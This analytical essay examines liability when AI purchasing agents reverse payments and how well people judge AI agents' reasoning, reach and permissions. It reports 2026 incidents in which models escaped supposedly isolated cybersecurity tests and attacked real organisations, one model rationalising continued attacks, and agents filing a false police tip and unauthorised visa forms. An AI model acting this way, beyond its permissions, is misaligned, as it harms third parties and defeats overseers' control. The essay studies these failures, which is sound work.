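Someone other than the owner may also pay the compensation. Mușat (2026) reports in *American Express's ACE Developer Kit* that American Express plans to protect both cardholders and merchants from the cost of agent errors when the agent has submitted the customer's authenticated instructions. This would protect the supplier, but it might leave the owner with a reason to cheat. An owner that regretted a purchase could blame its agent and benefit from a reversal, while the supplier kept its 3 and the card company paid. The card company would then face the supplier's old problem of telling honest customers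 from dishonest ones, which helps explain why it wants a record of what the customer approved.

### Errors that the owner could not foresee

The main objection to making owners pay is that they would bear losses from mistakes they could not have predicted. The manufacturer may have tested its agent carefully and told it never to reverse a payment, and would still have to cover the loss if the agent reversed one.

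In the custom-order example, owners would usually be better off with this burden. With full compensation, a mistaken reversal leaves the owner with 1 instead of 3. If a share ε of custom orders are mistakenly reversed, a custom order is worth 3 − 2ε to the owner on average, which is more than the 2 from a standard order if fewer than half are mistakenly reversed. Without compensation, the supplier might not make custom goods, and the owner would get only 2.

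This argument is weaker when a single error can be very expensive. If a mistake left the owner with −97 instead of 1, custom orders would be worthwhile only if no more than one in a hundred went wrong. An owner might not be able to confirm an error rate that low with a few weeks of testing. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, under which owners pay even if they were not careless, could discourage people from using AI agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

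In response to this objection, Blycha and colleagues argue that the legal test is generally whether a kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. Agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions in several published incidents, so anyone who deploys an agent should expect that kind of harm. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the owner. The reply is strong when an owner has ignored an obvious precaution, such as disconnecting the agent from a service it does not need. It supports liability for carelessness more than strict liability, which they treat as an open question.

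There is also an economic reply. The owner chooses the model, the tools and the limits, and the supplier can't change any of them. Without liability, the owner gains 4 from a mistaken reversal, so it has no financial reason to prevent one. Liability gives the owner a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. If no precaution would have helped, liability only determines who pays. The case for charging the owner is then that it profits from using the agent and may be able to spread the cost over many orders, although a large supplier that deals with hundreds of small owners might be better able to spread it.

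Liability works poorly against an owner with few assets. Arbel and colleagues propose companies that would hold property in their own names, so a supplier would at least have somebody to sue. But a company with assets worth less than 1 could reverse a payment, lose everything it owned and still be better off than if it had paid.

Full compensation can also make suppliers careless. If the supplier gets 3 whatever happens, it has no reason to query an order for 50,000 brackets from a customer that normally buys 500. Apparent authority limits this problem because the supplier must reasonably believe that the agent has authority. The UNCITRAL provision on surprising actions has a similar effect.

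A counterparty has the most reason to check an agent's authority when the next step cannot be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks call for stricter limits on liability and authority than reversible ones. A supplier of custom brackets, for example, cannot turn them back into sheet metal. Before cutting, it could ask for the version of an AP2 mandate in which a person sees and signs the final order. This makes using an agent less convenient, but an owner who has approved an order for 50,000 brackets can no longer blame the agent for the number.

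## How accurate are people's assumptions about AI systems?

A supplier that cannot check an agent's authority has to act on assumptions about the agent's reasoning, capability and permissions, and it can be wrong about each. It may turn down a good trade because it expects the agent to notice a chance to reverse the payment, when the agent would have overlooked it. It can also misjudge the agent's capability, which here includes the tools and connections that determine what the agent can reach, such as a link to a payment service. Finally, it can be wrong about permissions, for example by assuming that the owner has forbidden reversals when the owner has allowed them.

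### Do people overrate an AI system's reasoning?

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, paid 72 students to play a guessing game. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins £3, which is shared if players tie. Two thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so there is no reason to pick a higher number. If everyone realises this, the limit falls to about 44, and so on down to zero, which is the equilibrium. People usually stop after a few steps and pick numbers well above zero.

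The students played this game against two other students, and later in the session against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. They didn't see any results until the end. The average choice was 29 against people and 23 against the models, a difference that would be very unlikely if the type of opponent didn't matter (p = 0.004). Half the students chose a lower number against the models than against people, by 18 on average, and 38% chose a higher one, by 7 on average.

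Much of the difference came from students who chose zero. Three did so against people and 11 against the models. When asked why, six of the 11 said the models could work out the answer. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing the same number as everyone else, so that all three players would share the prize.

Both models had in fact chosen 50. Claude's explanation was that 50 balanced the risks of being too high and too low. ChatGPT confused the game with another.

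The students' mistake cost them nothing, because any number below 50 wins the whole prize when both opponents choose 50. Choosing zero, for example, makes the average 33.3 and the target 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. A student who chose zero expecting to share £3 with two perfect reasoners therefore got all of it. The choices are also a poor guide to what the students believed, because zero beats any two opponents who both choose the same higher number. It is a sensible choice whether someone expects two perfect reasoners or two identical poor ones. The evidence that students overrated the models' reasoning therefore comes mainly from their explanations, which only the 11 who chose zero gave in any detail.

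Practice may also explain the difference, because every student played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played the models. In one of the four sessions, students played this version of the game before any other task. Without that session, the difference in averages falls to 4 and is no longer statistically significant (p-value 0.153), although zero remains more common against the models. The instructions also described the opponents as "advanced" language models, which may have encouraged students to expect a lot from them.

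Barak and Costa-Gomes report that students who reasoned well were more likely to choose zero against the models. This is plausible, but their figures for this group are inconsistent. They classify 16.7% of the students as strong reasoners, which would be 12 people, but one of their tests includes 17.

The models date from 2023, so the study is evidence of what people believed, not of what AI systems can do now. Beliefs that overestimated Claude 2 may be about right for a later model. But newer models have not always played well either. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested language models with rock-paper-scissors and prisoner's dilemma experiments used to study people. Even models built for step-by-step reasoning sometimes struggled to find a good strategy when they had to adapt to an opponent.

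AI agents that deal with each other also have to make assumptions about each other's reasoning. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) had language models play the two-thirds guessing game, telling them in one version that their opponents were humans and in another that they were other AI models. The models treated people as the less rational players. A purchasing agent with this tendency might choose a different strategy against a human supplier than against a supplier's AI agent, even if the two would behave identically.

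The closest thing to an experiment on errors about capability is Anthropic's test marketplace, where owners failed to notice that a weaker model was costing them money. People can also be wrong about which systems an agent can reach, and the best evidence of that mistake comes from accidents.

### Testers who thought an agent was cut off from the internet

AI developers test how well their models can attack computer systems to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In a common kind of test, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information from another machine on a closed network. Irregular, a security firm, builds and runs such tests for several developers.

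Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, but neither Anthropic nor the company Irregular knew this. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In six test runs, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations.

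Anthropic found this out only because OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July 2026, in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began to review its own records. It went through 141,006 runs and identified the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

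The review itself relied on a wrong assumption about which runs could have had internet access. Anthropic later reported that in August, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, it found more runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January. The belief that these tests were isolated had therefore been wrong for at least six months before anyone noticed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

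Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains one of the errors in more detail. The firm had invented a company for the model to attack and believed that no real company had that name, but a little-known website did. Nearly all runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model targeted the real site. Irregular now plans to repeat its checks before every run, because an assumption about what an agent can reach may become false after a test is designed, for example if somebody registers a matching name.

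Reading the records was unlikely to reveal the problem quickly. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that the records of any hacking test are full of suspicious activity. At a rate of one in 10,000, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have a 90% chance of finding no incidents. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to read about 30,000 runs. The internet connection was there whether or not a model used it, so testing it directly would have been far quicker than waiting for a model to reveal it. Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

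Three other developers had trusted the same firm's tests. *5th August 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had intended the tests to be isolated. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement included in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). Google's case became public last, in September, and accounts differ on how Google learned of it. *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* (The Brussels Times) reports that Google said it had detected the incidents itself in July, while *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* (Qazinform) reports that Irregular informed Google at the end of that month.

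| Developer | What people assumed about the tests | What the model reached | How the error came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A simulation with no internet access | Three organisations, and others in the fourth incident | Anthropic reviewed its own records |
| OpenAI | Isolated from the internet | A real website with the fictional target's name | Irregular told the developers in late July |
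| Meta | No internet access | Another company's service | Irregular notified Meta |
| Google | No internet access | Three companies | Google detected it, or Irregular informed Google, in July |

The entry for OpenAI relies on *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), which reports that Irregular told all the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic had informed Irregular of its own findings on 27 July. It therefore seems likely that at least some of the other developers discovered their mistake because Anthropic, prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, had looked for one. None of the published accounts describes a developer finding the open connection through a routine check.

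### How many mistakes was this?

Irregular argues that the cases all come from one issue in a single test scenario and are not really separate incidents. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who replies that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario, which also fits poorly with Irregular's account.

Each break-in was a separate harm to the organisation affected. But the four developers can't be treated as four independent examples when estimating how often testers are wrong about isolation, because they all relied on one supplier. Constantin similarly argues that four developers separately losing control of their models would be evidence about the models, whereas one badly configured test reflects how suppliers are managed.

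We also can't calculate an error rate from these cases, because we hear about false assumptions that led to a break-in but not about those that did no harm, or about the tests that really were isolated. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 measures how often a model left the simulation and did damage, not how often the testers were wrong about the connection.

The attack on Hugging Face involved a different error from the one in Irregular's tests, where the connection was open and the models used it. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* explains that OpenAI's model got through a barrier by exploiting a previously unknown weakness. A thorough check of the settings would have caught the error in Irregular's tests but probably not the one in OpenAI's, where the settings were as intended and the testers had underestimated the model.

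### What did the models take themselves to be allowed to do?

Anthropic first explained its incidents by saying that the models had attacked real organisations because they believed the organisations were part of the simulation. It based this explanation mostly on what the models had written while they worked. In September, Anthropic withdrew the explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

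The new assessment drew on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic made it clearer that this was false, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but continued much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

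Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company was reachable from the test network and the name matched. The instructions had not specified which systems were off limits. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of its permissions might therefore have prevented some of the harm, even with the connection open.

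A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real. In July this looked like a sign that newer models behave better, but when Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini also stopped after determining that the systems belonged to real companies, and that Google does not regard its behaviour as misaligned. Those three runs are some evidence of restraint, but they don't show how often Gemini would stop if someone repeated them.

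Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict any of this. The company has since built a simulated exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures apply to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly in this case, that the exercise was simulated.

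Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies whose assumptions were wrong. Anthropic has given METR wide access to investigate the four incidents independently. METR's November 2026 report about Anthropic is separate from that investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

People can also be wrong about how an agent will behave when they know exactly what it can access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took a series of unauthorised actions. In October, Anthropic reported some milder cases, which The Insider described in the Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. A Claude model used a form on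 a police website to claim that it might have information about a murder, and Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. No technical barrier prevented them from submitting the forms, but they were not supposed to.

In these cases, the people had set the agent's permissions themselves or could look them up, but they misjudged whether it would keep to them. A supplier faces a harder problem because it also has to guess what the permissions are.

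### How to measure beliefs about permissions

None of these experiments asked people what they thought an AI agent was permitted to do. The guessing game measured expectations about reasoning, the test marketplace measured whether owners noticed a difference in skill, and the accidents mostly show errors about reach and obedience. An experiment on permissions could use the custom-order example. (The design and numbers below are an illustration.)

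1. Researchers collect the settings of 100 purchasing agents that companies really use. For each agent, they record whether it has a connection that can reverse payments and whether its owner permits this. They then run copies of the agents in a properly isolated test to see which ones reverse a payment when they would gain by it.
2. People who work for suppliers see what they would normally see of such agents, such as a name, an agent card and an order.
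3. They estimate how many of the 100 agents can reverse a payment, how many are permitted to, and how many would. The closer each answer is to the truth, the more they earn.
4. They decide whether to make the goods in advance for an agent drawn at random, and receive the supplier's payoff from the game.

The three questions need separate answers because people may treat the answer to one as the answer to another. Suppose 60 of the agents can reverse payments, and 20 of those have permission and use it. Of the 40 that can reverse payments but lack permission, 8 do so anyway. So 28 agents would reverse a payment, which is below the supplier's limit of one third. If the other agents order custom goods and pay, the supplier earns 2.16 on average by making the goods in advance, compared with 2 for stock.

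A supplier who knew that 60 agents could reverse payments and assumed they all would do so would keep to stock and miss this gain. If the supplier knew only that 20 had permission, it would expect to earn 2.4 and make the goods, which is the right decision even though the estimate is too high. But if 16 of the 40 forbidden agents disobeyed instead of 8, the same supplier would earn 1.92, less than if it had kept to stock, even though its belief about permissions was accurate.

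Researchers could also show half the participants one extra fact, such as a signed statement that the owner forbids reversals. This should lower their estimate of how many such agents have permission to reverse payments. If their estimate of how many are able to do so falls just as much, they are probably treating a written rule as a technical barrier. To find out whether people make this mistake only about AI systems, researchers could ask the same questions about human purchasing staff, with half the participants answering about people first and half about AI agents first. Varying the order would avoid the problem in the guessing game, where everyone had already practised on human opponents.
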